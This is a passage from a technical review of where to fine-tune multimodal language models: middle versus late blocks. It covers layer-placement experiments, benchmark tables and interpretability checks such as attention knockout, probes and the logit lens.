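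Here $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the vector to a few dimensions, $\mathrm{Linear}$ is a learned map into the same small space, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the difference between the two results back to full size. They applied this to only 1% of the image positions and report results comparable to LoRA while training 287 to 1,150 times fewer weights. The method never changes a text position directly, so it can affect the wording of an answer only through the information that text positions take from the image. It could still change the style, because an adjusted image vector could work like a hidden instruction to answer briefly.

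According to Palacios and colleagues, Meta never updated the language weights of the much larger Llama-3.2-Vision-90B while training it on images. Instead, it inserted new layers after every fourth block, through which the text positions receive the image encoder's output. The model scored 32.5 on NaturalBench, which uses pairs of natural images to detect models that answer without using the image. This was the highest score among the eight models that Palacios and colleagues evaluated, but the model was also by far the largest. Good use of images evidently doesn't require tuning the original blocks, though here the new layers gave the model access to the image at many depths.

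A late-tuned model with a trained connector would score well above zero even if its late blocks had learned nothing. Measuring what those blocks contributed requires a comparison run that trains the connector on the same data but tunes no blocks.

### One fifth of a text model at a time

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) avoided the connector problem by using text models. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, they divided the blocks into five equal groups and attached LoRA matrices to one or more groups, keeping the total number of trained weights nearly constant. In OLMo2-1B, an open model with one billion weights, tuning only the top fifth gave an accuracy of 0.135 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, compared with 0.19 for tuning all the blocks.

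Tuning only the bottom fifth also did worse than tuning every block, scoring 0.22 against 0.27 in the 13B model and 0.25 against 0.29 in the 32B model. The best results came from tuning blocks in between. Tuning only the second fifth from the input brought the 7B model to 0.375, compared with 0.28 for tuning every block. A finer comparison on ToxiGen, the test of toxic statements, divided the 13B model into tenths. Accuracy rose from 0.450 for the first tenth to 0.477 for the fifth tenth, then fell to 0.382 for the last.

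Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the weights most in the late blocks. In the 13B model, the change was about 0.05 in the early blocks and more than 0.10 in the last one. A large change in a block's weights therefore doesn't reliably show that training that block is useful.

Zhao and colleagues also exchanged groups of blocks between the base model and its fine-tuned version. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing the first fifth of the 13B model lowered accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle blocks raised it by 0.003. These differences, a few tenths of a percentage point at most, are too small to rank the layers, though the paper reads them as support for the middle blocks. The training runs are much better evidence, and they support the less-efficient form of the claim for text. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether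 the model with a tuned last fifth had learned new reasoning or only a new way of presenting its answers.

### Middle blocks against all the others

Palacios and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison on images. They repeated the second training stage, visual instruction tuning, for two models:

- LLaVA-1.5-7B, with its standard training data.
- LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, which has 36 blocks, with a set of 780,000 examples. ("OneVision" below.)

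The researchers tuned blocks 6 to 16 of LLaVA and blocks 8 to 25 of OneVision, counting from block 0. They chose these ranges because measurements inside the models suggested that image and text information combine there. In separate runs they tuned the other blocks instead, and they compared both approaches with full tuning. They also trained the connector in every run, and the image encoder in every OneVision run. Each run made one pass through the data with the original developers' settings.

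The table gives average scores on 20 benchmarks, as percentages of the fully tuned model's scores. In the compositional tests, the model must pick the right caption from several that differ in details such as word order or the relation between objects.

| | LLaVA, blocks 6–16 | OneVision, blocks 8–25 | LLaVA, complement | OneVision, complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 98.2 | 101.2 | 92.5 | 98.5 |
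| Open-ended questions | 100.2 | 99.1 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Compositional tests | 101.1 | 100.3 | 95.1 | 100.5 |
| Captioning | 98.5 | 98.3 | 97.1 | 99.0 |
| All benchmarks | 98.9 | 100.4 | 93.7 | 98.0 |
| Training time | 86.1 | 75.7 | 92.4 | 79.0 |

Tuning the middle blocks worked better than tuning all the other blocks in both LLaVA and OneVision on 14 of the 20 benchmarks, and tuning the other blocks worked better in both models on none. The number of tuned blocks cannot explain this difference, because LLaVA has 11 middle blocks and 21 others, and OneVision has 18 of each. The advantage of the middle blocks also tended to be larger on benchmarks where models depend more on the image.

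Captioning is an exception. Training the outer blocks came within 1.4 points of training the middle blocks in LLaVA and slightly ahead in OneVision. CIDEr, the captioning metric, measures overlap in wording, so the outer blocks did relatively well where wording matters most. This fits the claim that tuning late layers mainly changes style, although a model still has to recognise what is in a picture to caption it.

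The complement run doesn't isolate the effect of late tuning. In LLaVA it trains blocks 0 to 5 and 17 to 31, so the lower score could come from the early blocks, the late ones or the untouched blocks between them. Palacios and colleagues also trained the input embeddings and the output layer in the complement runs but not in the others, which may have done some harm. LLaVA's complement run kept only 91.7% of the fully tuned model's performance on text-only benchmarks, while the run on the middle blocks kept 99.4%. The complement run's score on CommonsenseQA fell from 60.52 to 41.93. Damaged language skills may explain part of LLaVA's lower image score. OneVision's complement run lost no text performance, and its gap on images was less than half as large as LLaVA's.

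A further experiment isolates depth better because Palacios and colleagues always tuned eight consecutive blocks and varied their position in the stack. In both models, the average score was highest when these blocks were in the early-to-middle part of the stack, and lower when they were late. The best positions largely overlapped the ranges the researchers had already chosen.

### Eight late blocks against eight spread-out ones

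In an earlier quantitative comparison, *Activating Distributed Visual Region within LLMs for Efficient and Effective Vision-Language Training*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-Llama-3-8B-V, an open image model with 32 blocks, on 695,000 examples. They used LoRA on eight blocks at a time and also trained the connector. One set of eight was spread almost evenly through the stack (blocks 0, 4, 8, 12, 18, 22, 26 and 30).

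The average in the table covers ten tests, four of which have their own columns. DocVQA contains questions about scanned documents, and ScienceQA contains school science questions. RefCOCOg tests whether a model can match a description to an object, and its score measures how much the predicted region overlaps the correct one. Most TDIUC questions are about the presence, number and identity of objects.

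| Blocks tuned | DocVQA | RefCOCOg | TDIUC | ScienceQA | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 29.45 | 50.12 | 83.84 | 79.28 | 62.18 |
| Eight, spread out | 29.51 | 48.33 | 83.68 | 78.78 | 61.82 |
| 0–7 | 22.47 | 46.49 | 83.27 | 75.26 | 60.24 |
| 8–15 | 26.13 | 48.17 | 83.77 | 77.14 | 60.50 |
| 16–23 | 28.06 | 43.12 | 83.40 | 78.83 | 59.54 |
| 24–31 | 26.47 | 39.92 | 83.22 | 77.54 | 57.26 |
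| 0–3 and 28–31 | 29.76 | 41.79 | 83.26 | 77.99 | 60.09 |

The paper prints an average of 57.26 for tuning the last eight blocks, which seems to be an error because the ten scores in that row average 58.26. Tuning the last eight blocks ranks last with either figure.

The loss from tuning only the late blocks depends heavily on the task. This approach scored 10.2 points below full tuning on RefCOCOg but just 0.6 below on TDIUC. On DocVQA and ScienceQA, it beat tuning the first eight blocks. The result on DocVQA, which tests reading documents, would be hard to explain if late blocks could learn only style, unless tuning the early blocks did unusual harm.

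Wang and colleagues also varied the number of tuned blocks. Tuning four spread-out blocks still averaged 60.94. Tuning only the first and last blocks gave 60.00, more than tuning all eight late blocks. Tuning the last block alone gave 57.14. The one-block and two-block settings were each the best of several the researchers tried, which slightly inflates their scores. It also means the last block was a reasonable choice when only one could be tuned.

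### Why the two studies disagree about the best blocks

In both studies, tuning a group of late blocks worked less well than tuning an equally large group nearer the middle. The studies seem to disagree about which blocks are best to tune. Palacios and colleagues conclude that the middle blocks are sufficient, while Wang and colleagues recommend tuning blocks throughout the stack. In Bunny, tuning the spread-out set beat tuning blocks 8 to 15 by 1.3 points, although only two blocks in the spread-out set are in that range.

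Wang and colleagues suggest that neighbouring blocks hold similar representations, so tuning them together leaves a model less able to adapt to varied tasks. Differences between the experiments could also matter. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, while Palacios and colleagues used full fine-tuning, and the two groups used different language models and mostly different benchmarks. Neither group tested the other's preferred arrangement.

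LLaVA-1.5-7B is the only model that both groups trained, and their results on it are almost the same. Tuning eight spread-out blocks kept 99.0% of the fully tuned score on Wang and colleagues' tests, and tuning eleven middle blocks kept 98.9% on Palacios and colleagues' tests. Several arrangements may work well, provided some of the tuned blocks come early enough.

The penalty for late tuning may be smaller in a finished image model, but neither placement study measured it. The LLaVA-1.5 and Bunny runs started from a language model that had never trained on images, while OneVision's developers had already trained its language model on 85 million image–text pairs. A hospital that adapts a finished image model to its own scans starts with earlier blocks that have also been through instruction tuning on images. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, tuning the last two blocks of the finished model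 VILA raised its IconQA score by 29 points.

### What 92% of a score leaves open

Bunny kept 91.9% of its fully tuned average when only the last block was trained. This doesn't show that the last block can learn 92% of what the whole model learns about images.

Wang and colleagues also trained the connector, and their comparison has no run with zero tuned blocks, so the percentage that training the connector alone would have kept is unknown. The percentage also varies between models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, tuning only the last block kept 85.6%.

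Many benchmark points don't require the image either. In tests by Palacios and colleagues, the fully tuned LLaVA averaged 57.6 with images and 27.4 without them. On ScienceQA, it scored 67.8 with images and 64.3 without. If another version kept 92% of the 57.6 average, or 53.0 points, and also scored 27.4 without images, the part of its score that depends on images would be 25.6 points, which is 85% of the fully tuned model's 30.2.

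An average score can also stay high when a model loses an entire skill. Suppose a test has 100 questions about kitchen photographs, 92 on which objects are present and 8 on how many there are. A model that gets every object question right and every counting question wrong scores 92%, although it cannot count. Something similar seems to have happened, to a lesser degree, with Bunny, whose RefCOCOg score fell 23% while its TDIUC score barely changed.

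Strict scoring can also penalise a late-tuned model for its wording alone, so an 8% loss could reflect weaker comprehension, a different style or both.

### Putting untuned weights back

Researchers can also take a fully tuned model and restore some of its blocks to their state before the image training. Wang and colleagues did this with LLaVA, eight blocks at a time, and measured perplexity, which is the inverse of the average (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to each token of a reference text. Lower perplexity means that the model gives the text a higher probability.

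| Blocks restored to Vicuna's weights | OCRVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.43 | 30.55 |
| 0–7 | 1.87 | 38.49 |
| 8–15 | 1.93 | 32.35 |
| 16–23 | 2.18 | 16.47 |
| 24–31 | 2.11 | 17.47 |
| All | 80.75 | 175.10 |

Restoring blocks 24 to 31 lowered the perplexity on DocVQA from 30.55 to 17.47, so the average probability per token rose from about 3.3% to 5.7%. Image training had apparently made the late blocks worse at predicting the right answer for these documents. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that these blocks are not essential for visual tasks.

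On OCRVQA, which contains questions about text in pictures, restoring any quarter of the blocks lowered the perplexity, and restoring the first quarter helped most. But restoring all of them at once raised it to 80.75, so a drop after restoring one quarter does not by itself show that tuning that quarter was unnecessary. Each quarter may be dispensable only while the others stay tuned. Perplexity also depends on confidence, because a model that is very sure of a few wrong answers can have a high perplexity without making more mistakes. Restoring a block may therefore lower perplexity only by making the model less sure.

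Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned partial restoration into a method for improving models, which they call *PlaM*. From a chosen block $k_0$ to the end of the stack, they blend the attention weights of the tuned image model with those of the original text model:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = \lambda_1 W_{\text{text}} + \lambda_2 W_{\text{tuned}}$$

They did no further training and left the feed-forward parts, the encoder and the connector unchanged. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMStar, a benchmark whose questions require the image, they started at block 20 with $\lambda_1 = 0.6$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.4$, and the score rose from 33.77 to 35.29.

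The researchers tested five models with three to eight billion weights on nine benchmarks. The method improved every score. Excluding MME, which uses a larger scale, most gains were under two points, and the largest was for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on RealWorldQA, from 60.13 to 64.71. The researchers chose $k_0$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ separately for each model and benchmark, and picking the best of many settings will produce some improvement by chance.

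In LLaVA, blending text weights into the early blocks cut the score on the Chinese version of MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, by 9.9 points. Blending them into the middle blocks cut it by 8.2 points, and blending them into the late blocks raised it by 0.3. LLaVA's image training therefore seems to matter much more in the early and middle attention layers than in the late ones. In the four Qwen models, most of the differences between depths were below two points.

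The late layers may control more than style. The researchers report that blending raised the share of attention from instruction tokens to image positions in the late layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from about 0.1 to 0.3. High attention doesn't prove that the model used the information at those positions, but changing the late weights did alter how it processed the image.

The paper's masking experiment also qualifies its description of the late layers as a plateau, where access to the image adds little. Blocking the image from block 28 onwards in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 blocks, lowered the model's GQA score from 60.00 to 49.67. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, the score changed by only 0.2 points. GQA counts only exact matches, so some of the ten-point drop may come from a change in wording. Still, the last quarter of this model appears to use the image for some questions, and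 tuning those blocks could affect how well it does so.

### When the model has to produce speech or images

Understanding an input is easiest to distinguish from wording an answer when a model writes text. If a model speaks, its output side also has to produce the sounds, and errors there can affect more than style. For example, a model may correctly count three apples but say "tree" because it gets the first consonant wrong.

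Cuervo, Moumen and colleagues studied such models in the 2026 version of *LF2AR*. They adapted small text models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, to read and generate either speech or text rendered as an image. A single word takes many speech tokens or image patches, so they added two new layers before the text model to combine small units into larger ones, and two after it to turn words back into small units. Ordinary text skips the new layers. They trained all the layers together.

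The experiment on the effect of position compared three speech models built from the same 360-million-weight text model, each with four new layers and the same amount of training. The models had to choose the right ending for a short story. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Position of the four new layers | Text only | Speech only | Text story, spoken ending | Spoken story, text ending |
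|---|---|---|---|---|
| All before the text model | 90.9 | 82.4 | 76.8 | 81.2 |
| All after it | 90.6 | 80.7 | 70.6 | 82.8 |
| Two before and two after | 91.3 | 84.6 | 80.9 | 85.0 |

The split arrangement was best whenever speech was involved. The most relevant results are in the last column, where the ending is written and so doesn't pass through the new output layers. Even there, placing all four layers at the output worked slightly better than placing them all at the input. Cuervo and colleagues' explanation is that, without separate output layers, the last blocks of the text model have to learn the fine detail of speech and lose some of their ability to predict words. They found the same loss in two larger open speech models, SpiritLM-7B and GLM-4-Voice-9B. Extra output layers can thus help preserve how the rest of the model processes its input.

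The new output layers can also draw on earlier states. Let $c_i^{(l)}$ be the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ of $L$. Instead of receiving only the last state, the output layers receive

$$\tilde{c}_i = c_i^{(L)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \omega_i^{(l)} c_i^{(l)}$$

where the weights $\omega_i^{(l)}$ sum to one and depend on the input. The trained model mostly used the lowest layers, which hold the details of the sound, and turned to the deepest layer mainly around word boundaries, where it has to choose the next word. When the researchers replaced these weights with fixed ones, accuracy on spoken stories with text endings fell from 85.0% to 83.9%. An output side built like this isn't subject to the limit on frozen blocks in its usual form, because it can recover a detail that the later blocks have dropped.

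This evidence comes from added layers in a model that was trained as a whole, so it doesn't show what tuning only the existing late blocks would achieve. Speech and rendered text also correspond to written text almost word for word, and Cuervo and colleagues say their findings may not extend to natural scenes.

### Models trained on images from the start

Every model in these comparisons was trained on text before it received images or speech, so its blocks already had different functions suited to text. The best blocks to tune may depend on those functions. A model trained on text and images together from the start could develop different ones. For example, its earliest blocks might learn to process image patches, and its late blocks might have to produce patches as well as words.

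Cuervo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, and Palacios and colleagues suggest comparing their results with models such as Chameleon and Emu3. None of the placement experiments described here trained such a model, so they give little reason to expect late tuning to work better or worse there.

Developers often call such models "natively multimodal", but Cuervo and colleagues note that people also use the term for text models that receive images or sound through a simple linear layer. Those models start with blocks organised for text, so the results above are more likely to apply to them. Anyone applying these findings to a "native" model therefore needs to know whether its training began with a finished text model or random weights.

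## Checking inside the model whether its use of the image changed

The placement experiments rank blocks by the scores that training them produces. A late-tuned model could score higher and still take the same information from each picture as before. Researchers can look for a change more directly by blocking the model's access to the image at a chosen depth or by measuring what its hidden states contain. They developed most of these methods on finished models or on models tuned in full, and some cannot detect anything when only the late blocks have changed.

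### What freezing settles in advance

Suppose again that a user tunes only the last two of LLaVA-1.5's 32 blocks. The hidden states up to block 30 cannot change for the same picture and text, so a probe on block 15 will be exactly as accurate after tuning as before, whatever the tuned blocks have learned. Equal accuracy at block 15 is therefore not evidence that tuning changed only the model's style of answering.

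To be compared on longer answers, both models must receive the same partial answer as well as the same question. The table shows which measurements can then differ.

| Measurement | Only late blocks tuned | Connector tuned as well |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, similarity or features below the cut | Cannot change | Can change, because of the connector |
| Output layer applied to a state below the cut | Changes only if the output layer was tuned | Can change |
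| Effect on the answer of blocking the image below the cut | Can change | Can change |
| Probe, similarity or features above the cut | Can change | Can change |

Blocking the image in a frozen block changes the later states in the same way in both models, but the tuned blocks may process those changes differently. The effect of blocking on the answer can therefore differ between the models even though the frozen block is identical in both.

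A probe on the image positions after the very last block is uninformative too, because no later block reads them.

### Blocking attention to the image

Attention is the only route from the image positions to the words, so researchers can close that route in chosen blocks and see whether the answer suffers. This method is attention knockout. If $s_{ij}$ is the comparison score between positions $i$ and $j$, the attention weight is

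$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + M_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik} + M_{ik})}$$

The mask $M_{ij}$ is normally zero for the current and earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones, which prevents the model from using later tokens. Setting it to minus infinity for an image position as well makes the attention weight on that position exactly zero.

Zhang and colleagues did this in a window of nine layers at a time. They compared the probability of the model's answer in a normal run, $p_1$, with its probability in the blocked run, $p_2$:

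$$\text{relative change} = 100 \times \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1}$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.32 is a change of −60%.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, blocking the flow of information from the image to the question in layers 0 to 4 lowered the answer's probability by about 60% on average. Blocking it around layer 10 caused a second drop, which averaged 21% for four of the six question types. The researchers then separated the image patches that show objects mentioned in the question from the rest. Blocking the other patches caused most of the early drop, and blocking the relevant objects caused most of the later one. The model seems to process the general scene first and the details it needs a little later.

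The position that produces the answer got its information from the question positions, mostly in the middle layers, and hardly any directly from the image. Blocking the flow from the question positions cut the answer's probability by up to about 30% for one type of question.

These experiments used only questions that the models already answered correctly. For a late-tuned model, the useful questions are those it got wrong before tuning and now gets right. If it still answers them correctly when no block can access the image, the new answers do not depend on the image, which is evidence against improved understanding. If it no longer answers them correctly when only the tuned blocks lose access to the image, those blocks have probably learned to extract something from it.

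The new answers may also survive when only the tuned blocks lose access to the image, but not when all blocks do. In that case, the tuned blocks use information that earlier blocks had already copied to the question. Knockout doesn't show whether they use it to count a third apple that the untuned model missed or only to put an old answer into a new format.

Knockout also puts the model in a condition that did not occur in training, so a drop in performance may come from the disruption itself. Blocking the same number of unrelated positions gives a baseline for this effect.

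### Skipping layers

Layer skipping also removes the work that a block does on the image vectors. Palacios and colleagues copied each image vector unchanged from the start of a range of blocks to its end and kept the text from reading the image in between. They report the result on a scale that runs from the score without an image to the normal score:

$$\frac{\text{score after skipping} - \text{score without image}}{\text{normal score} - \text{score without image}}$$

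The figure of more than 90% after skipping the first six blocks uses this scale. If a model scores 60 normally and 40 without the image, 90% means 58 points, not 54, which would be 90% of 60. Performance fell to the no-image level once the image had skipped about half of the blocks. When the researchers skipped only five blocks at a time, it did the most harm around layer 8 in LLaVA, 12 in InternVL2-8B and 16 in OneVision. Skipping the last few blocks made no difference.

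This can be reconciled with the drop of about 60% that Zhang and colleagues found near the input. Their window of nine layers around layer 4 reaches up to layer 8, where skipping did the most harm in LLaVA. They also measured the probability of the answer, while Palacios and colleagues measured benchmark scores. An answer whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.36 can still be the model's first choice, in which case the score doesn't change.

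Using both methods on the same blocks can distinguish between two functions. In OneVision, blocking attention between layers 6 and 12 did no harm, but making the image vectors skip those layers did a lot of harm. These blocks apparently prepare the image vectors for use in later blocks.

If a user tunes only the last two blocks, such preparation could happen only in the first of them, because the model doesn't use the image positions after the second. If skipping causes a larger loss than blocking, that would suggest the tuned blocks have learned to process the picture. With eight tuned blocks, more of them could do this preparation, so the test is more likely to detect it.

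Llama-3.2-Vision-90B allows a similar test because it brings in the image through separate layers, which researchers can switch off. The model retained 103.5% of its full score when Palacios and colleagues kept only the image layers between layers 10 and 65, and 39.5% when they kept only those outside that range. Because the percentages here are of the full score, part of the 39.5% may come from questions the model can answer without the image.

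### Information that is present but not in the answer

A probe and the logit lens can give different accounts of the same hidden state. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to the state after an earlier block, as if the remaining blocks did not exist:

$$P^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,h_N^{\ell})$$

With this method, Zhang and colleagues tracked how LLaVA-1.5-13B forms its answers. In the middle layers, the probability of the correct word in lowercase rose from almost zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the type of question. It then fell to almost zero, while the probability of the same word with a capital letter rose. Capitalization is a matter of form, so this is good evidence that late blocks do some formatting. It doesn't show that they do nothing else, especially since the experiment covered only short answers that the model got right.

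Palacios and colleagues' probes roughly matched the full model by about layer 14 in LLaVA, layer 16 in InternVL2 and layer 20 in OneVision. The logit lens reached that level only in later layers. A probe that makes as many mistakes as the full model also matches it, so a match does not mean the probe gets every question right.

A state with two numbers can explain the gap. Suppose that the state is $(-1, 0)$ when the photograph shows two apples and $(1, 0)$ when it shows three, and that the output layer's row for "2" is $(0, -1)$ and its row for "3" is $(0, 1)$. Both words then score zero for both photographs, so the logit lens gives each word a probability of 0.5. A probe that learns to read the first number is always right.

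If a late block copies the first number into the second, the states become $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$. For the photograph with three apples, "3" now scores 1 and "2" scores −1, so the probability of "3" is $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{-1}) \approx 0.88$. The block adds no information, but without it the model could do no better than chance.

Late tuning might teach a block to do this copying. The tuned model's correct counts would be a gain in comprehension if the untuned model gave wrong counts in every answer format, but only a change in style if it could already give the right count in another format. The probe result is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires checking the untuned model's answers.

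Palacios and colleagues also used a measure that separates the content of an answer from its letter. They gave the models multiple-choice questions about images from ten classes and changed the letter for each class from one image to the next. For each image, they found the 30 other images with the most similar hidden states and calculated the share that showed the same class. In LLaVA, this share peaked at 0.9 in layer 12, then fell below 0.4 in later layers as the hidden states regrouped by letter.

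### A study of diagrams

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) examine how much image information can go unused. They drew simple diagrams of five nodes connected by arrows and asked Qwen3-VL-8B about them. The model did well on many questions, but it gave the direction of an arrow correctly only 53.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Yet linear probes could recover the direction from its hidden states with better-than-chance accuracy.

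Early versions of the probes scored misleadingly well, almost perfectly, at some image positions because they output a colour found there whether or not it belonged to the right node. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams without the node or arrow in question and requiring the probe to detect its absence.

Their evidence is still uneven. For image positions, they report the best position in each layer and count anything above chance as a success. With 200 diagrams for a two-way question, the accuracy of a probe that guesses has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best of many positions will often beat 50% by luck. The results from the words of the question are more convincing because, for most properties, accuracy jumped at the words that name the node or arrow.

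A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Yoshida and colleagues replaced the image states that the probes had read successfully with an average state, then did the same at random positions. The table shows how many more points of accuracy the 36-layer language model lost when they replaced the states chosen by the probe than when they replaced random ones.

| Question about | Normal accuracy | Chance | Layer 0 | Layer 18 | Layer 35 |
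|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of an arrow | 80.6 | 12.5 | −28.8 | −30.7 | 0.0 |
| Number of arrows entering a node | 53.7 | 20.0 | −19.7 | −3.9 | 0.0 |
| Direction of an arrow | 53.9 | 50.0 | −0.5 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Total number of arrows | 83.8 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For arrow colour, the model clearly used the image states up to the middle of the stack. The last two rows can't show whether it used them for direction or for the total number of arrows. Accuracy on direction was already so close to chance that it had little room to fall. For the total number, the probe succeeded at every position in most layers, so both versions of the test replaced the same states.

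By layer 35, replacing the image states made almost no difference to any of the eleven properties in the study. Only one block remains after that point, so a large effect was unlikely in this model. Making the same replacement just below the tuned layers would be a useful test of a late-tuned model. If the replacement had no effect before tuning but removed the gain from tuning afterwards, the tuned blocks would have begun to use the image states.

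Yoshida and colleagues cite a study that found a similar gap between probe results and the model's answers about whether objects are present, and traced it mainly to the output layer. If that is right, training a model's final layers could make it report objects it used to miss, which would be more than a change in style.

Late tuning cannot change the accuracy of a linear probe at the cut, where the tuned layers begin, but that accuracy is still a useful baseline. If the tuned model's accuracy rises to the probe's, its late layers have probably learned to use information that was already easy to read. If it rises higher, the late layers may be combining information in ways a linear probe cannot, or they may be guessing better from the question. Repeating the test without images would show which explanation is right.

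### Changing the question but not the picture

The logit lens follows particular words, so it is poorly suited to finding where a model decides on an answer before choosing how to express it. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, tried to find this point by changing the question while keeping the picture fixed. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B photographs of dogs and asked whether the image showed an animal, with "yes" or "no" as the only permitted answers. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the breed from the last position's hidden state. They then kept the probes fixed and changed the question in three ways:

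- **Wording.** They replaced "image" with "picture" or "show" with "feature".
- **Meaning.** They replaced "animal" with "plane", so the right answer became "no".
- **Format.** They asked for 1 or 0 instead of "yes" or "no".

In layers 1 to 4, the changes in wording and meaning made little difference. In the middle layers, even a new verb lowered the probe's accuracy, by about 40% at layer 13. In later layers, accuracy recovered for the changes in wording but not for the change in meaning.

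Yu and Lee warn against concluding that the late layers hold the model's decision, because asking about a plane changes both what the model has to look for and the word it has to produce. They write that probing accuracy alone "cannot disentangle" a decision from its formatting, so they also changed the answer format. With 1 and 0 as the answers, accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then declined. They conclude that LLaVA makes its decision in those layers and formats the answer from layer 16 onwards. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the rise lasted from layer 10 to layer 20.

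The format test shows that late states depend on the required form of an answer, but it does not rule out that late blocks also hold or revise the decision. The probe identifies breeds, which the question is not about, and it is not retrained when the states it reads change. When its accuracy drops, the states may still encode the breed in a form that a newly trained probe could read.

An adapted version would suit a late-tuned model better. Researchers could train a probe to count apples while the model answers in digits, then test it while the model answers in words. If tuning improves both how well the probe transfers between formats and the model's answers in both, that would be some evidence of better comprehension. A gain only in the format used in training would suggest a change in style. Only probes on layers above the cut are informative.

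### Do image and text states become more alike?

If a model understands a photograph, its hidden states might resemble those produced by a good description of the same scene. Palacios and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts containing the same question, one with an image and the other with a caption in its place. They compared the hidden states at the last position using a measure called information imbalance.

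For each of $N$ image prompts, the researchers find the most similar other image prompt. They then look up how that neighbour ranks among the caption prompts, where rank 1 is the closest. If $r_i$ is the rank for prompt $i$, the imbalance from image to text is

$$\Delta_{\text{img}\to\text{text}} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

Suppose the image states of three photographs, A, B and C, lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and the states of their captions lie at 0, 2 and 3.

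| Photograph | Nearest neighbour by image | Rank of that neighbour by caption |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 |
| B | A | 2 |
| C | B | 1 |

The ranks add up to 4, so the imbalance is $\frac{2}{9} \times 4 \approx 0.89$. If all three neighbours had matched, it would be $\frac{2}{9} \times 3 \approx 0.67$, the lowest possible value for three points. In general the minimum is $2/N$, which approaches zero for large samples, and unrelated states give about 1. The imbalance from text to image can differ from the imbalance from image to text, although not with three points. A lower value from text to image means the caption states predict the image states better than the reverse.

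Palacios and colleagues compared image and caption states, mostly using 3,000 prompts per dataset. After instruction tuning, the two matched best in the middle layers, around 6 to 13 in LLaVA-7B and 16 to 22 in OneVision-4B. Tuning had strengthened the match in those layers. Caption states were on average more informative than image states.

In a late-tuned model, a lower imbalance above the cut would be weak evidence of better comprehension, because the last position's state increasingly reflects, with depth, the word the model is about to write. If tuning teaches the model to answer "2" to both the photograph and the caption, the states may become more alike even if the photograph shows three apples. Comparing only prompts with the same answer would remove some of this effect. Captions also leave out details, so a model that has learned to notice the apple behind the bowl might match a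 caption less well than before.

### Evidence that images and text align late

Other research finds that image and text states match only in later layers. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with LLaVA-MORE, an image model built on it. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuild each hidden state from a few of them. They took dictionaries trained on the text model, trained them further on the image model's states, and measured how far each feature's direction had turned.

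Dictionaries trained on text positions stayed close to the originals at every depth. Those trained on image positions rotated sharply away from them in the early layers and aligned with the text dictionary only in the later layers. Naghashyar and colleagues also cite Venhoff and colleagues, who found that image states did not match text features in the early layers and began to align with them in the middle to late layers.

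Some of Palacios and colleagues' own figures support this. When they compared LLaVA-7B's image positions with caption words, instead of comparing last positions, the average imbalance between late-layer image and text states was 0.13 before instruction tuning and 0.14 after. In the middle layers, it fell from 0.47 to 0.33. The late-layer image states were thus the closest to text both before and after tuning, and tuning mainly changed the earlier ones.

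The findings may be compatible because they concern different positions. The last position gathers what the model needs for its answer, while the image positions represent the picture. *LatentLens* suggests another reason. It found that image vectors already resemble text states from the middle layers when they enter the language model. Comparing image and text vectors at the same layer would then show a poor match in the early layers and a better one later, even if the image vectors had changed little.

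Late tuning is worth taking seriously because, if image states are most text-like in the late blocks, those blocks may be where skills learned from text transfer most easily to images. But the model might not use the image states in those blocks, and the replacement at layer 35 in Yoshida and colleagues' study had almost no effect.

### Comparing features before and after tuning

Naghashyar and colleagues also looked for features that image training had changed. They selected those that were active on questions about images and were among the quarter whose direction had turned the most. About 5% of all features met both conditions, and they were concentrated in the middle layers.

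A changed direction doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, so they removed features one at a time. If $v$ is the feature's direction, with length 1, and $y$ is a hidden state, removal means

$$y' = y - (y^{\top}v)\,v$$

This leaves $y$ with no component along $v$. Removing a layer-7 feature related to "above" lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on matching questions about spatial relations, but by only 0.1 points on general image questions.

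*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, extended the experiment to compare a model before and after tuning. The team removed the same ten features, found in layers 4 to 15, from two versions of PaliGemma 2, a small image model. One version had been trained on images but not on instructions, and the other had been instruction-tuned. The table shows the change in accuracy on spatial relations, in percentage points, for five of the features and for all ten.

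| Relation | Layer | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right side of | 9 | −2.1 | −30.6 |
| Close to | 14 | −7.5 | −18.3 |
| Ahead of | 4 | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| Behind | 13 | +1.6 | −8.0 |
| Facing | 12 | +3.3 | −6.9 |
| Average of all ten | | −3.2 | −12.3 |

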